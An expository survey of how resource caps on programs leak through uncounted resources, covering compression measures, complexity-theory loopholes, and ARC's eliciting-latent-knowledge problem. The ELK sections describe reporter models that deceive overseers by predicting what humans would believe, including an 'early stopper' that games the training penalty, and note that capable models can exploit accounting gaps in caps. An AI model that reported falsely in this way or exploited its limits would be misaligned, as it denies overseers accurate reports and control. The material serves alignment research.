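Meta's Llama 2 compresses the text far better than the other methods when its 14 gigabytes of parameters are left out of the total size. Including them makes the compressed file 14 times as large as the original. The Hutter Prize record on the same text is 11.1 per cent of the original size, with everything counted.

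The adjusted figure depends heavily on the amount of data. If Llama 2 kept its rate of 8.9 per cent on more text of the same kind, it would compress better than LZMA2, even counting its parameters, beyond about 100 gigabytes. A one-gigabyte test is too small to justify a model of that size, however well it predicts. The essayist Gwern makes a similar criticism of the Hutter Prize, calling it "marooned on the wrong side of the scaling laws".

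A compression rate that leaves out the model's size doesn't show how much of the text the model predicted and how much it had already stored. Comparing models by this rate is still common. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) fits a curve to the rates of 80 language models, and the number of parameters alone accounts for 91.5 per cent of the differences between them. The rate is useful for choosing the best predictor, but capping it would put almost no limit on the model's size.

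The small transformer in the table beats LZMA2 even with its parameters counted. But Delétang and colleagues had trained it on the first tenth of enwik9, and it more than doubled the size of images and speech. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) tested whether small models could do better with broader training. It trained models with millions of parameters on 165 gigabytes of text, images or audio, or mixtures of these, then used them to compress a gigabyte of new data of each type. With parameters counted, some of these models beat both general and specialised compressors. The best result on audio was compression to 49 per cent of the original size, compared with 54 per cent for FLAC, a specialised audio format. The models did poorly on types of data missing from their training.

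The result doesn't count the 165 gigabytes of training data, which is correct for a description length. Whatever the model retained from the data is in its parameters, which are counted, and decompression doesn't require the data itself.

A compressor can also, within the rules, use a network without storing its parameters. It starts with an untrained network, uses it to encode the first piece of text, trains it on that piece and moves on to the next. The decompressor rebuilds the parameters by repeating the same training on the text it has already recovered, so only the training program and the encoded text count. Large transformers have achieved excellent results on enwik9 this way, according to the Hutter Prize's organisers, but they run too slowly to qualify. The method hides no content, because the parameters follow from the text and a short program, but rebuilding them takes running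 time, which description length doesn't measure.

### A description length for transformers

Counting two bytes per parameter can greatly overstate how much information a network contains, since many networks still work after heavy compression. But every compression method exploits only some kinds of pattern. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, look for a measure that would reward a transformer for finding any computable pattern, as Kolmogorov complexity does for programs.

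Shaw and colleagues start from a two-part code. Its first part is the length of the network's description, and the method for describing networks can be chosen freely, much like a programming language. They set a transformer's weights so that it interprets programs for a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A program z goes in through trainable values placed before the input, and the network's description length is |z| bits, the length of that program. The number of layers limits how many steps the program can take, and the length of the input window limits its memory. They prove that as both grow, the best total length falls to that of an ideal two-part code, plus a constant, and they call a measure with this property asymptotically optimal.

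Searching through programs isn't practical, so they also construct a version that works with ordinary training methods. It assigns short descriptions to weights that cluster around a few shared values and longer ones to weights that need precise individual settings. They prove that this version can be asymptotically optimal too.

They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. A transformer with weights set by hand had a description length of about 870 bits and was right on every test sequence, including ones longer than those in training. Training from random weights with the same objective produced a network of 2.8 million bits that fitted the training data but scored only 60.4 per cent on the longer sequences, compared with 56.4 per cent for ordinary training. The hand-set solution was far better by the objective's own measure, but the optimizer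 didn't find it. Someone setting a cap can therefore conclude from a measured length of 2.8 million bits only that the task needs no more than that.

The additive constant, which includes the interpreter's weights, also remains. Shaw and colleagues note that it becomes negligible only as the data grow more complex. They leave transformers that call external tools to future work, so their measure doesn't yet specify how much an exempt call should add to the description length.

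### Fixing the language before the data

Fixing the language before anyone sees the data is the usual answer to the objection that every choice of language is arbitrary. According to that objection, if the billion-bit dataset takes 8 bits in V and a billion in U, neither figure is more correct than the other.

For random data this works almost perfectly. The chance that some program of at most n bits prints a randomly drawn string of N bits is below 2ⁿ⁺¹⁻ᴺ, by the same counting of programs as in the argument about generalization. With n at 8 and N at a billion, that will never happen by luck. V could have its 8-bit program only because its designer already knew D. Entrants can even choose a language after seeing the data, as long as the list of languages is fixed beforehand and the bits needed to identify their choice are added to the program's length. Picking one of 1,024 languages adds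 ten bits.

Real-world data are harder to protect, because the people who built the language may have already seen them. The enwik9 text comes from a 2006 copy of Wikipedia, and most large language models since then have probably been trained on much of it. If a contest announced today used enwik9 and included such a model in its language, fixing the language first would not protect the test data. The test data must either be newer than everything in the language or have stayed secret, and the Hutter Prize's organisers doubt that anyone can ever be sure of secrecy.

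*Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) requires the programming language, compiler and hardware to be general-purpose, publicly available and not designed to improve a result on the benchmark. This excludes V, but not a general-purpose language model that happens to have been trained on the text.

Naming a language doesn't settle how to measure a program's size. In *Question about Python option*, Harly H. (2023) asked the Hutter Prize's organisers how they would calculate the size of a Python entry, since a Python file, unlike a compiled program, can't run without an interpreter. The version also matters, because the 92-byte solution to Task 48 works only if `hash` returns the same values for the same input, and those values can change between Python versions. A designer should therefore fix the version and the full list of installed packages.

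Fixing the language and using fresh data still leaves general knowledge uncounted. If the language includes an English dictionary, every program that handles English becomes shorter, whatever text the organisers choose later. The choice of language can also change which of two programs is shorter. A 200-byte program that calls a 20-kilobyte library is shorter than a self-contained 250-byte program if the library isn't counted, but much longer if it is. A fixed language lets a designer compare programs written in it and supports the inference from small size to generalization, but it doesn't limit how much the whole system contains. To account for the whole system, the designer can report the size of the installed environment next to the size of the program, or count a library once when many programs share it. For a 200-byte program in a 50-megabyte environment, the byte cap covers one part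 in 250,000 of the installed material.

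## Capping time or memory when some operations are free

Description length doesn't measure how long a program runs, so a designer who wants to limit computation has to cap running time or memory. Such a cap depends on what counts as one step or one bit of storage, much as a size cap depends on the language the program is written in. Complexity theorists have studied several machine models that leave some steps or storage uncounted, and for some of these models they can prove how much more the machine can compute as a result.

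### Arithmetic at one step per operation

Starting with 2 and squaring repeatedly, forty times in all, gives 2^(2⁴⁰), a number about 1.1 trillion bits long that fills 137 gigabytes. If every multiplication counts as one step, a convention called unit cost, this takes forty steps. A cap on the number of operations in a Python program would allow the same growth, because Python's whole numbers can be of any length and `x * x` is one operation whether `x` has one digit or a billion.

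One long number can hold many short numbers side by side, so a single multiplication can work on all of them. Shamir (1977), in *Factoring Numbers in O(log n) Arithmetic Steps*, used this to find a factor of a whole number n in a number of arithmetic steps proportional to the bit length of n. RSA encryption is secure only if factoring is slow on ordinary computers.

The method starts with a fast way to compute factorials. Squaring 1001 gives 1,002,001, and squaring that gives 1,004,006,004,001. The three-digit groups are now 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, the binomial coefficients for four, and the middle one is the number of ways to choose two things from four. A third squaring puts 70, the number of ways to choose four things from eight, in the middle. For even n,

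n! = (middle coefficient for n) × ((n/2)!)²

so 4! = 6 × 2² = 24 and 8! = 70 × 24² = 40,320. Three squarings of 1001 supply every coefficient this needs. Shamir does the same in binary, with blocks of n bits instead of three digits, and cuts out the middle block by dividing by powers of two. If n is odd, he first uses n! = n × (n − 1)!. The number of steps grows with log n, whereas multiplying the numbers from 1 to n one after another takes about n steps.

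To factor n, Shamir looks for the smallest i for which n divides i!. This i must share a factor greater than 1 with n, because otherwise n would already divide (i − 1)!. When n is composite and greater than 4, i is also smaller than n, so the shared factor is a proper factor of n. For n = 18, i is 6, because 18 divides 6! = 720 but not 5! = 120, and the greatest shared factor is 6.

If n divides i!, it also divides every later factorial, so a binary search finds the smallest such i after about log n tests. Computing each factorial separately would take about (log n)² steps in all. Shamir arranges the search so that the tests share their squarings, which keeps the total proportional to log n.

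Nobody can factor large numbers this way in practice, as Shamir acknowledges, because the largest number in the calculation has about n² bits. If n has 100 digits, that is about 10²⁰⁰ bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### How much unit cost is worth

A machine that adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides whole numbers at unit cost can solve not only factoring but every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the input, however long it takes. Most theorists believe that some of these problems have no polynomial-time algorithm on an ordinary computer. The results that relate unit-cost machines to PSPACE go back to Schönhage (1979), in *On the Power of Random Access Machines*, and Bertoni, Mauri and Sabadini (1981), in *A characterization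 of the class of functions computable in polynomial time*.

The machine also can't solve problems outside PSPACE in polynomial time. A number built in t steps can have about 2ᵗ bits, too many to write down, but the position of any one bit takes only about t bits to write. An ordinary machine can therefore simulate the calculation by working out individual bits when it needs them. *Computing with and without arbitrary large numbers* (2013) credits this method to Schönhage. Bertoni and colleagues studied functions with numerical answers. *Recursion schemes, discrete differential equations and characterization of polynomial time computation* (2018) summarizes their result as showing that the functions the unit-cost machine can compute in polynomial time are exactly those that count how many sequences of guesses lead a machine with polynomial memory to "yes".

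The same 2018 paper notes that, under unit cost, a machine that can only add and subtract computes in polynomial time exactly what an ordinary computer does. Each addition gives a result at most one bit longer than the larger of the two numbers, so forty additions lengthen a number by at most forty bits, whereas squaring doubles its length each time.

Leaving out only division may be a partial remedy, because the machine then has no direct way to cut a block out of the middle of a long number. But even deciding whether a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications gives a positive result appears to be hard. In *On the Complexity of Numerical Analysis*, Allender, Bürgisser and colleagues place this problem in the counting hierarchy, a family of classes inside PSPACE.

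The standard fix is to count the steps in each operation according to the length of its operands. The forty squarings then take about 1.1 trillion steps, half of them for the last squaring. Another option is to limit the length of every number, as processors do with 64-bit words. A FLOP is also an operation on numbers of a fixed width, so a cap in FLOP doesn't have this particular gap.

Charging an operation by the length of its input works only if the real work grows at about the same rate as that length. It works for arithmetic because the best methods multiply two L-bit numbers in only slightly more than L real steps. It would not work for Opt, the optimizer from the earlier discussion of minimal circuits, which searches 2ⁿ strings but is charged for n evaluations.

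### A query tape outside the memory limit

Memory caps have a similar problem with the queries that a program sends to an oracle. Theorists often study machines whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the input length, so a machine with a million bits of input might have 60 bits of memory. It can reread its input but can't store a copy of it. If the cap counts the tape on which the machine writes its queries, the machine can't pass its whole input to the oracle.

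Ladner and Lynch (1976) therefore left the query tape out of the memory bound. This exemption is unsafe for nondeterministic machines, even though they can't read back what they write on the tape. A nondeterministic machine may guess at each step, and it answers "yes" if any sequence of guesses leads to that answer. With 60 bits of memory, it can normally remember at most 60 guessed bits, but the free tape can hold any number of them.

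Suppose the input is a logical formula with 1,000 variables, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies it. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. The machine copies the formula onto the query tape, then guesses the value of each variable and writes it there too, without keeping it in memory. The oracle only has to check whether this assignment satisfies the formula, which a machine with logarithmic memory can do if it can reread the assignment.

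Neither the machine nor the oracle is powerful alone. Without an oracle, every problem that a guessing machine with logarithmic memory can solve has a polynomial-time algorithm. Another small-memory machine could do everything the oracle does. The extra power comes from the uncounted tape, so examining only the oracle would not reveal its source.

Ladner and Lynch proved that the gain is real for some other oracles. A guessing machine with logarithmic memory can determine whether the oracle accepts at least one string of length n by guessing a string on the query tape. A polynomial-time machine with the same oracle can try only a small fraction of the 2ⁿ strings, and Ladner and Lynch constructed an oracle for which every such machine fails at this task.

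Ruzzo, Simon and Tompa (1984) kept the tape free but required the machine to behave deterministically from the first symbol of a query until the oracle replies. The query can still be long, but it now depends only on the input and the machine's configuration when it starts to write. If 60 bits are enough to record that configuration, there are at most 2⁶⁰ possible queries for a given input, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments in the example. In general the number of possible queries is polynomial, so a polynomial-time machine with the same oracle can go through them all.

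### Advice prepared before the clock starts

A time cap usually starts when the program receives its input, so it misses any work done beforehand. Complexity theory represents the results of such work as *advice*, an extra string that the machine gets for free. The advice may depend on the length of the input but must be the same for all inputs of that length. P/poly is the class of problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length. Circuits of polynomial size can solve exactly the same problems, since the circuit for each input length can have the advice for that length built in.

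P/poly contains problems that no algorithm can solve. One example is the unary language that contains the string of n ones exactly when program n eventually stops, where all computer programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. But a machine given one bit of advice for each input length can decide this language by checking that its input consists of ones and then printing the bit. The definition of P/poly requires only that the right advice exists, not that an algorithm can compute it.

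For the first 10,000 programs this comes to 10,000 free bits, which are the table of answers. If running time didn't matter, 14 bits would be enough, because they can encode how many of the 10,000 programs stop. A machine could run all the programs in parallel until that many had stopped, and the rest would never stop. This might take longer than the age of the universe, so under a time cap the table replaces an enormous amount of computation, even though a short program could produce it from the 14 bits.

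Most problems don't have such a short table. There are 2²⁰ inputs of 20 bits, so a complete list of yes-or-no answers for them takes 2²⁰ bits (about a million). A thousand bits of advice can't encode most such lists. The unary language needs only one bit per length because it can contain only one string of each length.

A limit on a trained network's running time covers only the work it does after it receives a question, not the training that set its parameters. Because training is itself a computation, the parameters can't hold the answers to an undecidable problem in general, but they can hold the results of months of work on thousands of processors. To limit how much precomputed information the network can store, the designer also has to cap the total size of its parameters.

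### Memory that must go back unchanged

Suppose a program may also use a large disk already filled with other people's data, provided it restores every bit by the end. The program can't know in advance what is on the disk. Buhrman, Cleve and colleagues showed in 2014 that such a disk can still help. They called the model catalytic computation, after chemical catalysts, which take part in a reaction without being used up.

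For example, suppose one subroutine can add an unknown number x to register A or subtract it again, and another can do the same with y and register B. The program has to add the product xy to a third register, C, but has no clean place to store x or y. It takes the following steps, where A and B mean the registers' contents at that step.

1. Add A × B to C.
2. Add x to A, then subtract A × B from C.
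3. Add y to B, then add A × B to C.
4. Subtract x from A, then subtract A × B from C.
5. Subtract y from B.

If A holds 7, B holds 4, x is 3 and y is 5, the changes to C are +28, −40, +90 and −63. They add up to 15, which is xy, and A and B again hold 7 and 4. The original values of A and B cancel out of the sum, whatever they are. Since the procedure adds its result to a register, larger calculations can use it as a subroutine.

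*Frontier Space-Time Algorithms Using Only Full Memory* (2026) formally defines a catalytic machine as one with an ordinary work tape of length s and a catalytic tape of length c. The machine must produce the right answer and restore the catalytic tape for every possible initial content of that tape. In catalytic logspace, s is logarithmic and c polynomial in the length of the input. According to *Collapsing Catalytic Classes* (2025), Buhrman and colleagues proved that this class contains every problem that machines with logarithmic memory can solve by guessing or with random bits, and also problems thought to be beyond both, such as computing determinants. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a proof that randomness does not let machines with logarithmic memory solve any more problems, which makes the comparison with random bits less impressive.

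Having to restore the disk also limits how much it helps. On a given input, two runs that start from different disk contents can never reach the same overall state, because they would then continue identically and end with the same contents, so at least one would fail to restore its disk. The available states are therefore divided among the runs for all possible contents, which leaves each run only polynomially many steps on average. So a machine without such a disk can fill its own memory with random bits and run the same program in expected polynomial time. If the program didn't have to restore the disk, it would have a polynomial amount of ordinary memory and could solve every problem in PSPACE.

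Researchers still don't know how much more a program can compute if it can use a full disk and then restore its contents. Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan (2026), in *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors*, note that catalytic logspace might contain every problem with a polynomial-time algorithm, or might be far weaker. An auditor checking a memory cap therefore can't conclude that a program made no use of shared storage just because the storage is unchanged after a run. The model also counts only space, and *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026) points out that it ignores the physical resources needed to restore the memory.

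### Borrowing from a program's own memory

The same technique saves memory even when all of it counts toward the cap, because a program can borrow registers already in use for something else. The main example is tree evaluation, where the task is to find the value at the root of a binary tree. Each leaf holds a short string, and each inner node has a table that gives its value for every pair of values its two children can have.

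The obvious method works up from the leaves and has to remember about one unfinished value per level. For an input of length n, there are up to about log n levels with values of up to about log n bits, so this takes on the order of (log n)² bits. Theorists thought it plausible that no method could do much better. James Cook and Ian Mertz showed in 2024 that log n × log log n is enough. They add each value to registers that already hold other data, and make the old contents cancel with a more general version of the multiplication trick:

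P(v) = P(ωx + v) + P(ω²x + v) + … + P(ωᵐx + v)

Here x is the old content, v is the value just added, and P is a polynomial of degree less than m representing the node's table. In this arithmetic 1 + 1 = 0, and ω is an element whose first m powers are all different, with ωᵐ = 1. Every term containing x is multiplied by a sum of powers of ω that equals zero. The term without x appears m times, and one copy remains because m is odd.

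Henzinger and colleagues compare their method with two by Cook and Mertz, leaving out constant factors and letting ε be any positive number.

| Method | Ordinary memory | Borrowed memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working up from the leaves | (log n)² | none | polynomial |
| Cook and Mertz, 2020 | log n | √n | polynomial |
| Cook and Mertz, 2024 | log n × log log n | none | more than polynomial |
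| Henzinger and colleagues | log n | 2^((log n)^ε) | polynomial |

The second and fourth methods use the least memory if the cap excludes borrowed memory. If the cap includes it, the 2024 method uses the least, though it is slower.

Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, used the 2024 method to prove that any t-step computation on a multitape Turing machine (one that reads and writes on several tapes) can run in about √(t log t) memory. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, that is about 6 million bits. The best earlier general result, from the 1970s, was t / log t, or about 25 billion bits.

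Williams cuts the computation into blocks of b steps. What happens in a block depends on only a few earlier blocks, namely those that last changed the stretches of tape it uses. These dependencies form a tree with about t/b levels, whose values are about b bits long. The obvious method needs roughly (t/b) × b = t bits for this tree and saves nothing. The method of Cook and Mertz needs about

b + (t/b) × log b

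bits, and choosing b near √(t log t) makes the two terms about equal.

Saving this memory can take an enormous amount of time, up to 2 raised to a multiple of √(t log t). So a memory cap without a time cap limits computation much less than it seems to, even when no calls are exempt. Williams's proof also works for machines that consult an oracle, as long as no query is longer than about √t × log t. Each query then fits into memory that the bound already counts, so there is no free query tape.

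Williams could not extend the proof to random-access machines in general, which resemble real computers more closely because they can jump to any memory address. Henzinger and colleagues report that a September 2026 result by OpenAI covers them. Its method simulates T steps of a one-tape machine in about T^(2/5) memory, which implies about T^(4/5) memory for random-access machines.

### Whether training would find such programs

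All these theorems show that a program within the cap exists. That is enough to refute a guarantee of the form "no program within this cap can do X", but a designer can't use it to predict what a particular training run will produce. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* proves that a transformer of constant size can simulate any Turing machine with given limits on time and memory, if the transformer's context window is long enough. The proof constructs the network without training it. In Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment, training failed to find a far shorter solution that the researchers could set by hand.

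Limits that hold for every program also hold for learned systems. If the only arithmetic a machine can do in one step is addition and subtraction, training cannot make it solve in polynomial time a problem that has no polynomial-time algorithm. Such theorems usually describe growth and leave out constant factors, so they seldom give a number for a specific cap. A designer who needs a number has to calculate it for the particular system, as with the earlier bound for a circuit that calls a sorting routine.

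Some of the assumptions have no counterpart in real systems. No computer can follow every sequence of guesses at once, and nobody can supply uncomputable advice or store 10²⁰⁰ bits. But smaller versions of the same gaps are practical to exploit. The 137-gigabyte number fits on an ordinary disk. A program can pack thousands of values into one operand, send a query longer than its own memory, or load a table that took a year to compute.

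Some gaps are also easier for a search to find than others. A search that can call a larger model will probably come across the forwarding program. Gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of parameters used in training) seems much less likely to rediscover Shamir's use of binomial coefficients. But a language model that writes code doesn't have to rediscover it, because the method has been in print since the 1970s.

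Models have also begun to find new constructions of this kind. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the T^(2/5) simulation. Henzinger and colleagues write that GPT-6 Astra suggested the idea of a decoder, one of the two mathematical objects used in the final version of their method. If a capable model writes the capped program, the designer should assume that the model can use any published trick that fits the accounting rules, and perhaps some unpublished ones.

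## Capping a reporter that reads a predictor for free

Complexity theorists mostly treat free storage or free steps as a loophole that weakens a cap. In research on eliciting latent knowledge, a problem in AI alignment, the designer partly wants the loophole. A small model has to report what a much larger model has computed, and it can stay small only if it doesn't have to repeat the larger model's work. Researchers hope that penalizing the small model's size or running time will steer training towards honest reports.

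### Two reporters that fit the same answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on alignment. Its running example is an AI system that operates the defences of a building to protect a diamond. A *predictor* forecasts what the camera will show after any proposed sequence of actions, and the system looks for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences look good only because they swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor's calculation must reflect the tampering somewhere to forecast the video correctly, but the video doesn't show it.

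The designer therefore trains a second model, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People supply the training answers, but only for situations where they can be confident about what happened. To make the analysis concrete, Christiano and colleagues assume that people and the predictor both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The human network might have one variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

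Training can then produce either of two different reporters. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human ones. It searches the points in space for the diamond and reports whether it is in the room. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, and predicts what a person would conclude from them. The two agree whenever people judge correctly, so they fit the training answers equally well. But if the diamond is stolen in a way that nobody could notice on camera, the translator reports that it is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

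The reporter is the capped artifact here, and its reads of the predictor's state are the exempt calls. Training minimizes the sum

answer loss + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty matters. Since both reporters have the same answer loss, the one with the lower penalty wins.

Christiano and colleagues reject a penalty as soon as they find one plausible predictor for which training with that penalty would favor the simulator, because they want a method that works however training shapes the predictor. Their counterexamples are thought experiments, which can show that a penalty isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in practice.

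### Penalizing size

A human simulator needs a full description of how people model the world and draw conclusions from what they see. A translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, so one might expect it to be smaller. The designer could widen the gap by training a reporter to answer only one question. The translator would then need only a few definitions, while the simulator would still need most of its description of how people think.

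A very large predictor can reverse this. The simulator's size depends on the human model, which doesn't change when the predictor grows. The translator's definitions may get longer with every layer of detail that separates the predictor's concepts from human ones. If the predictor works with fields and atoms, the translator may need a very long definition of "person" to count the people in a room.

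The report makes this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that change by three simple rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 square, and they explain these counts with a short list of objects, one of which moves diagonally at a steady speed. The simulator needs a description of how each object behaves, while the translator needs its exact pattern of cells. Writing down a pattern of a million cells with no regularity takes about a million bits, but describing that object's behavior as "moves diagonally" takes no more bits than it would for an object made of five cells.

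Counting the predictor's size would not help, because it would add about the same amount to both reporters. The predictor may make the simulator even smaller. A good predictor probably already contains a model of human behaviour, because people appear in the scenes it forecasts, and the simulator could call that model instead of including its own.

### Penalizing running time

A penalty on running time gives the translator a better chance against the simulator. To answer even one question, the simulator has to work through the human model from the video, whereas the translator may be able to look the answer up. Large predictors are still a problem. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables and the translator must process most of them, it will take a long time even if each step is fast. But the predictor has already done the hard inference about what is happening in the room, and the translator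 can reuse the results.

This is why the designer wants the reads to be free. A reporter without access to the predictor's state would have to repeat all that reasoning, and honest answers would lose their main advantage. The advantage can also grow with the predictor. Under a size penalty, the translator can save at most the size of the human model. Under a time penalty, it can save all the time a simulator would spend on inference, and that time can increase when the simulator does the best inference it can on a bigger computer.

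The training data can further increase the computation a simulator needs. Suppose the person who plans the tampering also supplies the answers, and the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that this person might have thought of. A simulator has to check the predicted video and actions for signs of all 100. If the predictor forecast the video correctly, it has already identified the weakness the person used, and a translator can read that from the predictor's state.

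The counterexample is a dataset in which the simulator can do all the inference it needs in a fixed number of steps, so a large enough predictor again makes translation slower. To avoid this, the designer needs problems that the predictor solves and that the simulator can solve only with a great deal of computation. No computer could do exact inference about everything in the real world, since that would include breaking strong ciphers, but the predictor could not break them either. Neither reporter could then give the right answer, so such problems would not favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less conclusive than the one against size penalties, and leave open whether a suitable dataset exists.

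### Charging for the predictor's work

Free reads also help the simulator, because the predictor's final output is the predicted video, which the simulator can read without it counting toward the cap. The translator can often stop reading earlier. If a robber takes the diamond and a fake screen in front of the camera rips an hour later, the translator can answer once the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator needs the rest of the video to determine whether people will see the rip.

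The next proposal therefore counts toward the reporter's total all the computation the predictor needed to produce the values the reporter reads. Suppose a full prediction takes 10¹² operations, and the predictor has computed what happens to the diamond after 6 × 10¹¹ of them. The translator adds 10⁷ operations and the simulator adds 10⁶. These figures are invented, as are those for a third reporter, the early stopper.

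| Reporter | Predictor's operations it relies on | Its own operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 1,000,000 million | 1 million | 1,000,001 million |
| Direct translator | 600,000 million | 10 million | 600,010 million |
| Early stopper | 400,000 million | 100 million | 400,100 million |

If the penalty counts only the reporter's own operations, it is ten times larger for the translator than for the simulator. If it also counts the predictor's operations, it is 40 per cent smaller for the translator than for the simulator.

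The penalty has to include the reporter's own operations, even though they are small in the table. If they weren't counted, a reporter could read only the predictor's raw inputs, which add nothing to the penalty upstream, and redo the whole prediction itself. Every reporter's penalty would then be zero. Counting these operations at a reduced rate would also move the work into the reporter, but the order in the table would stay the same because each reporter's penalty would be the same fraction of its total. Christiano and colleagues use a simpler arrangement in their pseudocode, with no free reads. The reporter receives the predictor's inputs and the random numbers the predictor used, then recomputes whatever it needs, and the time this takes counts toward its penalty.

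The early stopper defeats both versions. It follows the predictor's calculation and answers "yes" as soon as it finds an argument that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is safe. Suppose a skilled robber first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. After 4 × 10¹¹ operations, it is clear that people will see nothing wrong, but not yet whether the robber will take the diamond. The early stopper stops reading there and says that the diamond is safe.

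Training doesn't penalize this shortcut, because the training answers come from situations where people are right. If a robber in the training data tampers with the camera and then leaves empty-handed, the correct answer is "yes", and the early stopper reaches it sooner. In the example, searching for such arguments takes 100 million operations per question and saves 200,000 million when it succeeds, so it reduces total computation if it succeeds on more than one question in 2,000.

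Still, the early stopper is a better result than a plain simulator, because it must contain a translator for the cases where it finds no shortcut. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the designer might learn the shortcuts separately and then remove them, leaving the honest part. They estimate a less than 50 per cent chance that improved penalties would force a typical bad reporter into this form.

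### Giving the reporter credit for what it reveals

A translator works with only one predictor. For example, it might answer a question about the diamond by checking whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would produce gibberish with any other predictor. A simulator needs to find only the actions and the video, so it works with many predictors. One penalty therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors for which a reporter gives plausible answers. A training algorithm can't count these predictors, so it would search for an alternative predictor that works with the reporter and penalize the reporter more if a simple one exists.

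The logarithm is there because it measures information in bits. If a reporter works with very few predictors, knowing the reporter narrows down which predictor it reads, so the reporter's parameters also shorten the description of the predictor. This reduction partly offsets the bits used for translation.

This idea goes back to an earlier scheme of Christiano's, in which honest answering must "pay for itself". A model has one shared description of the world and two small parts that produce answers. The honest part takes 10,000 bits because it must define the terms of ordinary language. The simulating part takes only 1,000 because the description of the world already includes people, and this part just points to what they would say. If the shared description takes N bits, a plain preference for short models favors the simulating part, since the total is N + 1,000 bits instead of N + 10,000.

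Christiano proposed to learn both parts together with half of the world description, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. Training would then fill in the other half on the condition that the two parts agree on the training questions. Very few descriptions of human behaviour make people use words exactly as the honest part does. If only one in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ does, the condition saves 10,000 bits, and the total is

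(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000.

The honest part now adds nothing to the counted size. This accounting does not count calls to the world description, but it subtracts the bits that the honest part saves in the world description from the honest part's own size.

The credit can offset the extra size that honesty requires but cannot exceed it, so Christiano needed something else to break the tie. He suggested a second, more careful labelling process that would catch some of the errors in the first. Training could also defeat the scheme by making one part a copy of the other, in which case their agreement would provide no information about people. The scheme deals only with simulators that use the shared model's knowledge of people. Christiano later noticed that a simulator with its own simple human model could still be smaller than a translator, and the ARC report concentrates on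 that case.

A bad reporter can avoid the penalty on working with many predictors by making sure it works with only one. It memorizes what its predictor looks like and makes a few random checks before it answers. It simulates a human if the checks succeed and answers nonsense otherwise. Memorizing takes little space if the predictor is simple to describe, even if it is enormous, like a simulation in which every atom obeys the same few laws. A real predictor must also describe how the world starts out, including the people in it, and that description can't be short. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough to make the penalty work but don't consider the matter settled.

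### Checking answers against one another

A reporter's answers may form a suspicious pattern even if each one is plausible. In one of the report's examples, a harmless-looking action X leads to undetected camera tampering 49 per cent of the time. The system stops the robber another 1 per cent of the time, independently of the tampering. People don't know that X has anything to do with cameras, and they consider tampering and a successful defence equally unlikely, at 1 per cent each.

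After X, the diamond looks safe about half the time. When it does, a simulator has to explain why, and in human terms tampering and a safe diamond are equally good explanations. It therefore reports each in about 25 per cent of runs, but almost never both together. Independent events with those frequencies would coincide in about 6 per cent of runs. The translator reports two independent events, so a penalty on unexplained negative correlations would favour it.

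A bad reporter can look for such patterns and adjust its answers to remove them. This takes extra computation, but most of it depends on the size of the human model, so it stays small next to a huge predictor. The reporter also needs to know where human expectations are wrong, which would normally mean running the predictor many times. But a model only twice as detailed as the human one might reveal the same errors. If the predictor is 10¹² times as large as the human model, many runs of the intermediate model still take far less computation than translation. Christiano and colleagues say that this argument is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check might give honest answers a large advantage.

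### Limiting what the reporter can read

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new approaches to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* list 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions from 197 proposals, with $274,000 in awards. Several proposals limit how much of the predictor's state the reporter can read, instead of counting the computation that produced that state toward the reporter's cap.

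If the reporter can choose what to read as it goes, it can behave like the early stopper, because predicting what people will believe sometimes takes far fewer values than determining the truth. One variation trains another model to reconstruct the video from what the reporter has read, and penalizes the reporter if the reconstruction succeeds. This has the same weakness, because the values needed to predict the human's belief may contain less information about the video than those needed to determine the truth.

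The designer could instead fix in advance which values the reporter may read for each question. This would suit a predictor that always stores facts about the same place in the same variables. But a predictor might keep a list of statements about the world and add new ones in whatever order it derives them. The answer to a question would then have no fixed position, so an honest reporter could not rely on the preset values to contain it.

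Other entrants proposed training many reporters on random parts of the state, hoping that some parts would allow translation but not simulation. Suppose a translator needs 1,000 particular values and a simulator needs 10 others. The chance that a random part includes all 1,000 but omits at least one of the 10 is at most about 1 in 270, whatever share of the values the designer keeps. Such a low chance might be tolerable, because Christiano and colleagues would reject an action if any reporter in a varied group warned of tampering, so one honest reporter could be enough. If the translator needs a million values, the chance falls to about 1 in 270,000.

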